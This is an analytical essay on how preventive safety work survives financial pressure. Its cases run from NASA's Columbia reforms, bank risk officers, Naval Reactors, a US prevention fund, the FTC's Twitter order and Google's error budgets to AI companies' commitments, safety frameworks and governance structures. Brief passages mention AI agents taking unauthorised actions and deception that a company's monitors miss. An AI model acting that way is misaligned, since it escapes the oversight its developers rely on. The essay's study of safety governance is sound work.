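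Accident counts won't soon show whether financial pressure reduces prevention. An 80 percent chance of detecting a 12 percent difference in accident rates between two equally large groups of companies, at the usual level of statistical significance, would require about 2,450 accidents in total. Detecting a doubling would require about 70. AI companies have had only a few publicly known incidents as serious as the Hugging Face breach, and no catastrophe.

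AI companies may also have weaker incentives to prevent harm than the companies in the studies. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was 6.1 percent lower for each standard deviation of additional injuries, so companies had a financial reason to prevent injuries and apparently still cut back on prevention. An AI catastrophe could do far more damage than the responsible company is worth, but the company's shareholders can't lose more than they invested.

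Researchers could learn more, and sooner, by measuring preventive work directly. They could check whether AI companies shorten safety tests near the end of a quarter, or whether launches go ahead with more unresolved warnings when revenue is close to a forecast. Counts of near misses would also help, but they depend on honest reporting. Rose found that higher profits at large airlines were associated with more reported incidents, but she couldn't tell whether the airlines had more incidents or just reported more of them.

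## What has protected preventive work in other fields?

Preventive work has lasted best where someone could block a specific decision, such as a launch, and the people who wanted the launch couldn't easily take that power away. Governments and companies have tried at least five ways to protect preventive work: separate authority, protected tenure, reserved money, legal orders and automatic rules. All five have weaknesses, and reserved money has proved especially easy to redirect.

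### NASA's safety offices and the Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 after foam debris hit its left wing during launch. Foam had been striking shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. Outside reviewers had been telling NASA for years to make its safety offices independent.

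Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices in 1967, after a fire killed three astronauts in a ground test, but the offices still depended on the programmes they oversaw for funding. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created an office at headquarters but didn't give its head that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still relied on the programmes for funding. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies, called for central funding of safety staff, but NASA had still not adopted it by 2003.

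Each NASA programme "bought" safety services from the safety office at one of the agency's centres, and its budget affected how much it could buy. The programmes therefore sustained "the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". The manager of the whole shuttle programme had one person on safety staff.

These offices were under severe pressure. According to the journalist Warwick, the shuttle's budget and workforce shrank by 40 percent in the 1990s. Meanwhile, building the International Space Station on schedule required more flights. NASA cut the number of mandatory inspections by more than half. In 2000 it proposed a set of safety upgrades to keep the shuttle flying until at least 2012, but then rejected or postponed nearly all of them.

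Safety work at NASA suffered from isolation as well as money problems, and more funding might not have fixed the isolation. During Columbia's last flight, a group of engineers with the right expertise studied the foam strike, but they had little direct contact with the managers running the mission, who had decided that nobody needed pictures of the damage.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board. According to Spaceflight Now, only this authority could grant waivers, which let a flight go ahead without meeting a standard. Headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

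NASA appointed Admiral Walter Cantrell to run the new authority in August 2004, according to NASA's plan for returning the shuttle to flight. Senior engineers received "warrants" to set and waive requirements for particular systems, such as the orbiter. Headquarters paid for this work, the engineers didn't report to programme managers, and either side could take a dispute over safety to headquarters. SpaceRef reported that the outside group that reviewed the changes felt NASA had met the intent of the board's recommendations on management.

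The arrangement didn't last long in that form. In early 2006 a new administrator began replacing the warrants with a system in which NASA's existing engineering departments held the authority. These departments still reported up to the administrator through a separate chain of command from the programme managers. Minutes of a NASA (2018) council meeting show that technical authorities were still part of the agency's checks and balances, and that NASA had been reviewing whether they did what the board intended. The principle survived, but one administrator had been able to redesign the arrangement within two years.

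Flight records can't show whether the reform made the shuttle safer. Two of its first 114 missions ended in disaster. At that rate, NASA would have had a 70 percent chance of completing the next 20 flights safely even if it had changed nothing.

### Strong risk managers at banks

Banks make a better test, because there are many of them and the 2008 financial crisis hit them at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) on the strength and independence of their risk management. Those with higher scores before the crisis had less exposure to extreme losses during it, fewer bad loans, and better operating results and share returns. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, higher scores also predicted lower exposure to extreme losses and higher profits relative to assets.

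A cautious bank might hire strong risk managers and also make safer loans, in which case the risk managers would get credit for the bank's general caution. In an earlier version of the study, which covered the 74 largest listed companies, Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by controlling for differences between companies that stayed constant over time, and the link held. But a board that suddenly became worried could still have promoted its chief risk officer and cut risky lending in the same year.

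Outside supervision also seems necessary even when companies have internal controls. In 2018 a US law relaxed oversight of some large bank holding companies. *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) found that these companies then became riskier, both individually and for the financial system. Their profits and market values rose and their compliance costs fell, so their shareholders had good reason to welcome the change.

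### Separate teams or embedded staff?

An embedded safety specialist who objects to a launch may be objecting to her own manager's target, and that manager also decides her pay and her next project. Members of a separate team with its own budget can object at less personal risk, and this independence is the usual reason for having such a team. The Columbia board had a related worry that quality inspectors at Kennedy Space Center might become too "familiar" with the work to judge it well, because NASA had moved them into the department that prepared shuttles for flight.

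A separate team also makes it clear who is responsible for the overall risk. Before the Columbia accident, no office in the shuttle programme was responsible for assessing how risks combined across the vehicle's systems. Boeing analysed hazards within each subsystem, and from 2001 the programme no longer required it to consider the shuttle as a whole. If an AI company embeds its safety specialists in different teams, it can easily end up with no one responsible for assessing how risks combine.

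But separate teams often know less. The board described safety staff who had to either approve the engineers' analyses or dispute them in meetings where the other side "almost always has more information and analytic capability". Embedded staff hear about a problem in conversation, before anyone has written it down. They can also influence a design while it is easy to change. A flaw in a training plan may take an afternoon to fix if an AI safety specialist spots it then, but it may require another training run once the model is finished.

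Having a separate safety team can also make engineers careless if they come to think of safety as someone else's job. The team may also struggle to recruit good people. At NASA, careers in safety had lost prestige by 2003, which must have made it harder for safety staff to win arguments with the shuttle's engineers.

The choice between embedded staff and a separate team depends partly on whether a company tends to miss problems or to ignore them. Suppose embedded staff notice 90 percent of serious flaws but get the company to act on only half of those, while a separate team notices only 50 percent but gets action on 90 percent of those. Either arrangement stops 45 percent of the flaws. A company with both would stop about 70 percent, if the two groups' failures were unrelated. Alternatively, it could give its embedded staff independent pay and a right of appeal. If the company then acted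 on 80 percent of the flaws they noticed, they would stop 72 percent of all serious flaws without a separate team.

These percentages are invented, but they illustrate that where specialists work and who controls their careers are separate choices. A company can seat safety staff beside its developers while someone outside the project sets the safety staff's pay and hears their appeals. However, developers may become guarded around a colleague who reports to someone else. OpenAI's 2026 merger put safety staff and researchers under the same vice-president, which kept them close but reduced the safety staff's independence.

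In the US Navy's submarine programmes, engineers with deep knowledge of the equipment own its technical requirements and are responsible for its safety. Programme managers, who answer for cost and schedule, can't waive those requirements. In the Navy's nuclear programme, senior headquarters staff also rotate through field posts to stay familiar with daily operations.

NASA's 2006 redesign gave technical authority to the engineering departments that knew the hardware, which makes it easier to defend. Its weakness is that those departments also do the programme's daily engineering work.

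Embedded staff are probably better at preventing frequent, modest failures, because knowing the work matters most there and it soon becomes clear who was right. For rare disasters, NASA's experience and the bank study both support giving someone outside the project the final say, although neither directly compares independent specialists with equally capable embedded ones.

### Eight years in charge of the Navy's reactors

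Naval Reactors, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, is responsible for the reactors on the Navy's ships from design to disposal. Its director has unusually strong job protection. An executive order of February 1, 1982 sets an eight-year term and requires the president to approve the appointment (Reagan Library, 1982). The director runs the programme's offices in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and the secretaries of both departments can remove the director early only if they both agree.

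Federal law also protects the naval reactors program. The U.S. Code section *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* gives the program's director direct access to the energy secretary, so managers in between can't block a warning. A president can normally cancel a predecessor's executive order, but Congress has provided that the one governing this program "shall remain in force until changed by law". Congress restated that rule in December 2025, in the U.S. Code section *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025).

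Naval Reactors, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, has to work with a fleet that needs its ships at sea. Commanders run the reactors day to day, but an independent division of Naval Reactors sets the limits they must stay within. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the nuclear navy had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident by 2003.

The Navy's 5,500 reactor-years without an accident are enough to put a rough upper limit on its accident rate. If the true rate had been above about one accident per 1,800 reactor-years, the Navy would have had less than a 5 percent chance of such a record. But the record doesn't rule out a lower rate that would still be worrying. At the upper limit, a fleet of 100 reactors would have an accident every 18 years on average.

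It's also hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to the director's tenure, because the board praised the programme's training, its written technical reports and its insistence on hearing minority opinions. The Navy also controls the design of its reactors and faces no commercial competition.

A longer term makes a director more likely to be in charge when a disaster happens. With the 2 percent annual risk in the earlier example, the chance rises from 6 percent over three years to 15 percent over eight. That is still low, so a long term alone won't make a director face the full consequences of a rare disaster.

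Long tenure should help more with upkeep. In the earlier example of a team that skipped maintenance, a manager who left after 18 months benefited from the cut, but one who had to stay for eight years would spend about six of them dealing with the consequences.

Tenure protects bad directors as well as good ones, and a president who wants the director gone can still pressure both secretaries. Courts can also change the rules. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, lost their independence from the president in a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling, according to Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC*.

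Despite its good reactor record, the Navy lost two nuclear-powered submarines, the Thresher and the Scorpion, in the 1960s. Two months after losing the Thresher in 1963, it started SUBSAFE, a separate programme to prevent flooding. A submarine had to stay within depth and manoeuvring limits until independent certifiers had cleared it, which gave the fleet a strong reason to get the safety work done.

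### A prevention fund that Congress kept dipping into

The Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, created a Prevention and Public Health Fund to pay for things like screening, immunisation and research on prevention. The law provided the money, so Congress didn't have to approve new funding each year. This should have protected the fund from the short-term politics that usually favours disaster relief over preparedness.

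But Congress could still change the law. The Congressional Research Service's *The ACA Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2017) lists $1 billion for the fund in each of fiscal years 2020 and 2021, $1.5 billion in 2022, $1 billion in 2023 and $1.7 billion in 2024. The fund would not reach $2 billion a year until 2025. A later version of the law, in the U.S. Code's *Prevention and Public Health Fund*, delayed the $2 billion level again, to 2028. Automatic budget cuts also reduced what the fund received.

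In fiscal year 2013 the health secretary used almost half of the fund's available money to set up the new law's insurance exchanges, the marketplaces where people buy coverage. Both supporters and opponents of the fund objected, according to the Congressional Research Service. The exchanges were not what most people understood by prevention, though they may have been a good use of public money. Since 2014 Congress has decided each year where the money goes, which limits the secretary's discretion but subjects the fund to the annual bargaining it was meant to avoid.

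Even the money that reached public health agencies may not have increased their budgets. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) received most of the fund's early payments, and the fund supplied between 7.3 and 12.7 percent of the CDC's programme funding from 2011 to 2023. Yet the CDC's overall programme funding didn't rise after 2010 when adjusted for inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prevention and Public Health Fund*.

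One explanation is substitution. Suppose an agency has a regular budget of $100 million and gets another $10 million from a protected fund. If lawmakers respond by cutting the regular budget to $90 million, the agency is no better off, even though all the protected money was spent as intended. But lawmakers might have cut the regular budget anyway, in which case the fund prevented a real loss. The CDC's total budget would look the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the total which one happened.

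The law tried to prevent substitution by requiring the fund to increase spending "over the fiscal year 2008 level", but a baseline fixed in the past soon becomes easy to meet. With inflation of 2.5 percent a year, an agency that still spent its 2008 budget in 2023 could buy 31 percent less with it. OpenAI's compute pledge lost value for a similar reason.

The fund survived, and the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) still gives an example of its allocations. But its history suggests that reserving money protects prevention for long only if someone also protects the rest of the budget and the people who want the money can't rewrite the terms.

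### The Twitter employees who said no

In 2022 Twitter paid a $150 million penalty and accepted a 20-year FTC order because it had targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses that people gave it for account security. It had promised in an earlier order, in 2011, not to mislead users about privacy. The new order required privacy and security programmes, which an outside assessor approved by the FTC would review every two years. Only a small group of designated officers could make certain decisions about user data. The company also had to answer the FTC's written questions within 14 days, under penalty of perjury. These terms appear in X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside or, in the Alternative, Modify Decision* (2026).

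Five months later Elon Musk bought the company, and about two thirds of its employees soon left. Musk wanted several outside writers to see internal records for a series of articles called the "Twitter Files", and allegedly told employees to give them "full access to everything". Two senior security officials, Andrew Sayler and Seth Wilson, declined to give one of the writers direct access to Twitter's systems. Instead, they arranged what Wilson called a "safer alternative", which gave the writers details for their articles without showing them user information, according to Bloomberg News' *Musk Almost Violated FTC Privacy Order Before Twitter Staff Stopped Him* (2024).

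Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, told House Republicans in February 2024 that Musk's instructions would have violated the order if employees had carried them out. Khan had an interest in this conclusion because it justified the investigation, and the Republicans had accused the agency of harassing Musk. But the FTC had also interviewed the employees under oath.

The order probably made it easier for Sayler and Wilson to refuse. Because of it, they could tell their new boss that his plan might be illegal and cost the company millions of dollars, not only that it was unwise. They also had their own legal risk to consider, since a court had convicted Uber's former security chief of covering up a hack. They might have refused without the order, because security staff generally dislike giving outsiders free access, but the order gave them a reason that didn't depend on Musk trusting their judgment.

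Preventive work was not protected during the launch of Twitter Blue, a service that sold verification badges. Damien Kieran, the former chief privacy officer, testified that the company launched it without the normal privacy and security review. Sayler said that Musk ignored the security team's warnings about impersonation, and that the predicted abuse then largely happened. Kieran, the chief information security officer and the head of compliance all resigned in November 2022.

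The outcomes may have differed because the writers needed the security staff's help to get into the systems, while Musk could launch a product without the staff's consent. A legal order helps most when the people it protects control a step that nobody can skip. It also depends on experienced people staying at the company, and Sayler left in December 2022.

The FTC found no evidence that Twitter had violated the order but was still monitoring the company, according to the Sun Journal. In 2023, X, as Twitter is now called, asked a federal court to end the order and lost. In May 2026, it asked the FTC to end the order. X says that the order has cost it nearly $17 million, roughly $4 million a year, and that it has answered more than 200 FTC demand letters since Musk took over. It also argues that the order diverts engineers from innovation and holds back American leadership in AI, since X belongs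 to the same family of companies as xAI.

Some of X's other arguments are more serious. X says the FTC used its document demands to question the company about the views it allows on its platform. An order that lets officials ask for almost anything can become a political weapon, whoever is in office. X also says the order binds "a company that no longer exists", because everyone responsible for the original failures has left. But a protection that lapsed whenever a company changed hands would have been useless to Twitter's staff in late 2022, when they needed it most.

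X also points out that its outside assessor found no serious breach between 2023 and 2025. That finding alone doesn't show whether X no longer needs the order or the order is working.

Privacy groups opposed the petition and 12 states supported it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). The FTC does not appear to have announced a decision by early December. The order now depends on an agency that the president controls, so it is less secure than its 20-year term suggests.

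### Google's error budgets

Google's software teams use "error budgets" to try to settle the conflict between speed and prevention with an automatic rule, before anyone has a launch to defend. Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018) gives a sample rule for an imaginary mobile game.

A team that uses an error budget first chooses a reliability target, such as successfully answering 99.9 percent of requests. The error budget is the remaining 0.1 percent. If the service gets a million requests in four weeks, it can fail on 1,000 of them. While it stays within that limit, the team can release new features as usual. If it exceeds the limit, the team must stop all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults until the service meets its target again.

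Stopping changes makes sense because, by Thurgood's figure, they cause roughly 70 percent of outages. The rule also keeps developers from shipping a feature just because it is important, and reliability engineers from holding one back just because they feel nervous. If a single incident uses up more than a fifth of the four-week budget, the team has to investigate it and give at least one repair the highest priority.

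The rule leaves some room for judgment. A team can keep working on features if a company-wide network problem or another team's service caused the outage. The chief technology officer settles disputes over the calculation or the required response. Google Cloud describes an outage that used 70 percent of a 30-day budget and, with the usual background errors, pushed the service over its limit. Releases can continue if the engineers think such a problem is rare enough or that they have dealt with it adequately. Google Cloud says the policy deliberately "errs on the side of development velocity".

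These documents explain how the rule should work, but they don't report how often teams stopped releases or whether reliability improved. They therefore don't show whether the rule works well in practice or whether teams make an exception whenever an important launch is due.

An error budget also works only if failures are frequent enough to measure. Suppose the game's true failure rate is 0.2 percent, twice what the team allows. It would produce about 2,000 errors in four weeks, give or take 90, so the team would clearly be over budget. Now suppose an AI company accepts a 0.5 percent annual risk of catastrophe, but the true risk is 2 percent. More than 99.8 percent of four-week periods would pass without a catastrophe. The rule would let the company keep releasing until a catastrophe happened, when stopping might be too late.

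AI companies could use error budgets for their common failures, such as agents that take unauthorised actions. For rarer dangers, they would have to count substitutes such as near misses or failed tests. But counting only the problems people find gives teams a reason to look less hard. Google can measure failed requests automatically, but an AI company may never learn about deception that its monitors missed.

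### What the lasting protections share

The five devices differ most in who can undo them.

| Device | Who can change or end it | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's technical authority | NASA's administrator | The administrator moved it into the engineering departments in 2006 |
| Naval Reactors director's term | Congress, by passing a law | It has kept its legal force since the 1980s |
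| Prevention and Public Health Fund | Congress, by passing a law | Congress delayed the planned increases and took control of the spending |
| FTC order on Twitter | The FTC or a court | It survived a change of owner and a lawsuit, and X is trying again |
| Google's error budgets | Google's managers | Public documents don't show how often teams follow them |

The arrangements at Naval Reactors and Twitter have held up best, and in both cases the people under pressure couldn't change the terms by themselves. A fleet commander can't shorten the director's term, and Musk couldn't cancel the FTC's order. Both arrangements also gave someone control over a specific decision. NASA's safety offices, by contrast, gave advice that programme managers were free to ignore.

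A law isn't enough by itself. Congress could change the rules for both Naval Reactors and the prevention fund, but it weakened only the fund, probably because the fund's billion dollars a year could be spent on other things. Congress also passes spending laws every year anyway. Shortening the Naval Reactors director's term wouldn't free up that kind of money. Protection probably has to be stronger when the protected resource is valuable for other purposes, as chips are.

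The most admired examples deserve some caution. The Columbia board compared NASA with Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. It chose them because they had largely avoided accidents. Suppose 100 organisations have an independent safety authority that makes no difference, and 90 of them avoid disaster by luck. An investigator who studied only those 90 would find an independent authority at every one. To learn whether the authority helped, the investigator would also need to study the ten that failed and similar organisations without one.

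In the board's figures for rockets, launches that the Aerospace Corporation had checked failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. But the Air Force and commercial companies may have used different rockets, and the Air Force may have spent more on each one, so the checks may not explain all of the fivefold difference.

NASA had separate safety offices in some form from 1967 and still lost two shuttles, which can count as evidence against such offices. The board answered that the offices were never truly independent because they lacked their own money and authority. This is convincing in NASA's case because reviewers had complained about the funding 13 years before the Columbia accident. But if people judge whether an office was independent only after they know how it performed, they can blame any failure on a lack of independence. The bank study is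 more useful here because it scored banks on their risk management before the crisis and included the ones that did badly.

Most of these protections also came after something went wrong. NASA's offices followed a fire and the loss of two shuttles, SUBSAFE followed the loss of the Thresher, and the FTC acted after Twitter misused its customers' data. Naval Reactors is the main exception, because the Navy's nuclear safety programme began with its first nuclear-powered ship, before the Navy had a reactor accident to learn from.

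## Which promises, governance structures and laws have bound AI companies?

Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models whenever it couldn't make them safe enough, but it rewrote that promise in February 2026. Most other arrangements either haven't yet been tested when complying would be costly or let the company judge its own compliance. The bodies meant to protect the mission at Anthropic and OpenAI can choose directors or halt a release, but none appears to have direct power over the safety budget. A European code of practice requires companies to give risk management enough staff, money and compute, though it doesn't specify how much.

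The best test of whether a promise, governance structure or law binds an AI company is what the company does when complying would hurt its business. A company can keep a promise, reinterpret it without changing the wording, openly rewrite it, or drop it. OpenAI, for example, reinterpreted its compute pledge by telling senators that it covered safety efforts across the whole company. It also matters whether anyone outside management can object and be heard.

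### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. These included testing their models for dangers, protecting the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and empowering their trust and safety teams. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

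*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent.

Only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI developer, passed the indicator on empowering trust and safety teams. To pass, a company had to name its team and publish documents indicating that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection had built safety assessments into their launch processes and let their teams use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI failed this indicator despite its high overall score.

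All 16 companies, by contrast, reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards this, because listing a model's capabilities also advertises it. The difference suggests that companies most readily keep the promises that help them sell products, but two indicators out of 30 aren't enough to establish this.

The scores are based only on what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. A zero can therefore mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without publishing evidence, and the companies had never promised to publish most of that evidence. For example, eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but some had sensible reasons to keep their security details secret, and others developed few models of their own.

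A pass is also limited evidence, because Wang and colleagues deliberately gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them. Google, for example, passed the test on empowering teams even though it had split up its Responsible Innovation team in January 2024.

Some of the scoring also required judgment. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 75.6 percent of the time before discussing their differences. If both had assigned passes at random, at the average rate of 53 percent, they would have agreed about half the time. So the overall ranking is probably roughly right, but a difference of one or two indicators between companies means little.

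The study can't show whether companies kept the commitments when doing so was costly, because it didn't measure whether the companies had changed anything. The first seven companies to sign scored an average of 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the next eight. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited how the first group already did business. If so, those companies scored well partly for things they would have done anyway.

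Nobody was assigned to monitor the commitments, and breaking them carried no penalty. A company could have stopped honouring one without telling anyone, and outsiders might not have noticed. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place.

### What safety frameworks commit companies to do

Safety frameworks should be easier to check, because they set out a company's rules in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

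These low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, also helped write the risk management framework behind the criteria, and someone else's criteria could have produced quite different percentages.

The comparison between companies is more convincing. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Such a company would have scored 75 percent there, while the median was 20 percent. Companies can't easily blame this gap on immature science, since other industries have long run audits and appointed risk officers.

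Much of the frameworks' language also leaves companies free to do as they like when a decision becomes expensive. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say. If a framework says that executives may consider a pause, they can reject one after a brief discussion and launch the model without breaking the framework.

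Several frameworks also judge a model's risk in comparison with competitors' models. A reasonable argument for this is that withholding a model may prevent little harm if customers can get an equally dangerous one elsewhere. But if companies each allow themselves to release any model that is no more dangerous than one already on the market, a single careless release would lower the standard for all of them.

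Few frameworks made an independent person responsible for raising objections. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive role dedicated to risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments between versions without clearly justifying the change. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has corrected a mistake or backed away from a promise if it doesn't explain the change.

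Like the White House study, this assessment covers documents, not conduct. A company with a vague framework could still be careful in practice.

### Anthropic rewrites its promise to pause

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it couldn't put in place the safety measures their capabilities required. Anthropic made this promise without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

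Version 3, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the old text, a missing safeguard was supposed to stop the work, but the new text relies much more on public disclosure. Anthropic now publishes its safety goals and plans, and reports on the remaining risks of its models.

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, accused Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risk was under control. Dario Amodei replied in October that Anthropic had needed the flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the exchange. Amodei also defended Anthropic's long-standing strategy of a "race to the top", in which a careful company raises standards across the industry by showing that careful development is possible. He argued that the strategy works far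 better if the company is at the frontier.

On that view, Anthropic would lose influence as well as revenue during a long pause, while its rivals carried on. The argument is serious because one company's pause does little to reduce a danger that several companies are creating. Anthropic may also have learned that fixed thresholds are hard to apply. OpenAI had that problem in August 2026, when it couldn't tell whether Astra had crossed one.

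The weakness of the argument is that Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise. By 2026 its models were much closer to the capabilities that could trigger a pause, and a pause would have cost far more. The need for flexibility could also justify almost any change to the policy. People make binding promises because they expect to be tempted later, and a promise doesn't protect against that if its maker can drop it as soon as it wants more flexibility.

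Rewriting the policy openly was still better than reinterpreting it, because critics could compare the two versions and object, and Amodei answered them in public. In OpenAI's case, people disagreed about what the company had originally promised, which made it much harder to tell whether anything had changed.

Few people could have stopped the revision. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy, and the company consults its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the right to fill most board seats. There is no public sign that the trustees opposed the revision. Customers, regulators and the staff who had joined because of the old promise had no formal say.

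Anthropic has sometimes been more cautious than its policy requires. Amodei told Calvin that over the past year the company had made costly choices for safety, including strong filters against biological weapons and support for California's AI law when regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were very costly, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice. In November the company postponed a training run by at least six weeks, although Mowshowitz had concluded from its share-offering documents that it wouldn't slow down on its own.

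These decisions suggest that Anthropic's current leaders are willing to give up something for safety. But the decisions provide less protection than a binding promise would, because the leaders can decide differently next time without having to justify it to anyone.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's leaders?

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh a stated public purpose against profit and consider the interests of the people it affects. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

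Public benefit corporation status allows directors to be cautious more than it requires them to be. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that its directors had a duty to shareholders to sell, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than shareholders' financial interests.

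But directors who always chose profit could probably also claim to have struck a balance. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Anthropic has acknowledged part of the problem, writing that this legal form doesn't make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders".

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill that gap. The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it exists to serve a purpose rather than particular people, which is unusual for a trust. It owns one special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees choose their own successors, so neither management nor shareholders can simply vote in friendlier ones.

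Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that four of the trust's five seats were filled in late October 2026. The trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. That may be fine for choosing directors, but these trustees would need technical advice to judge whether Anthropic was neglecting its alignment research, and much of that advice would come from the company's own staff.

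The trust also lacked a working majority on the board shortly before the share offering. In the post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) counted seven board seats in early October, four of which belonged to the trust. One of the four had been empty since May, so directors chosen by the trust held three of the six occupied seats and couldn't outvote the others, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust could have fixed this by filling the empty seat.

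Public shareholders have little power because a special share gives the seven co-founders a voting majority. That share also counts in electing the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Investors who dislike spending on safety can sell their shares but can't outvote the founders. The founders hold the special share through a company they own together, and it lapses if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

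The exception, according to Lichtenberg, is that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share is split in the same proportions as the public's votes. Suppose three founders want to approve a merger that would bring in more chips, three oppose it because they fear the new partner would weaken safety work, and one abstains. Public shareholders would then effectively decide. The founders' protection against the market therefore depends on most of them agreeing, which may be hardest when safety is expensive.

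Although the special share protects the founders from losing a vote, they would still lose money if the share price fell. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would still leave each with almost $4 billion.

Others can overrule the trust. AI Lab Watch, a project that monitors AI companies, had warned that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation contained no such mechanism, so loops inferred that it had to be in the trust agreement, which was then secret.

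Anthropic finally made the agreement public on October 26 as an exhibit to its share-offering documents (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Mowshowitz concludes from those documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

If he is right, this is an improvement for anyone who worries mainly about impatient investors. It helps less if the founders decide to cut safety work. The founders would need employees' support to override the trust, and many employees care about safety, but employees also own stock and want the company to succeed. Employees who join a rival, including researchers who leave in protest, lose their special voting shares.

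Anthropic's promises to its suppliers are more precise than its promises about safety. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo. The chipmaker Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic instead of rent. The notes pay 9 percent interest if issued in normal conditions and 13 percent if issued in what the contract calls a "Breach Period". On $1 billion of notes, the difference is $40 million a year. A manager can see exactly what breaking that contract would cost, but Anthropic would owe no such charge for neglecting alignment research.

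### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, oversees OpenAI's business, which is also a public benefit corporation. The arrangement dates from October 2025, when OpenAI agreed terms with the attorney general of California that Delaware's attorney general endorsed. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, describes three terms that are meant to promote safety:

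- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation's board, has powers that could include halting the release of a product.
- On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission and not its finances.
- The foundation appoints all of those directors.

On paper, OpenAI's structure is stronger than Anthropic's in some ways. OpenAI's safety committee could block a particular launch, whereas Anthropic's trust would have to act through the directors it elects. OpenAI's directors also have to leave money out of safety decisions, while Anthropic's may balance money against safety.

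Ebrahim is more critical, arguing that the foundation, which owns only 26 percent of the business, has in effect given up nearly three quarters of its control. That seems overstated, because the foundation appoints every director, which gives it far more control than a 26 percent stake normally would.

His concern about overlapping boards is more serious. When he wrote in early 2026, all but one of the directors served on both the foundation's board and the company's. A director might therefore have to approve a launch plan on one board and then consider stopping the launch on the other. That director would know the model well but would find it awkward to challenge a plan they had already supported.

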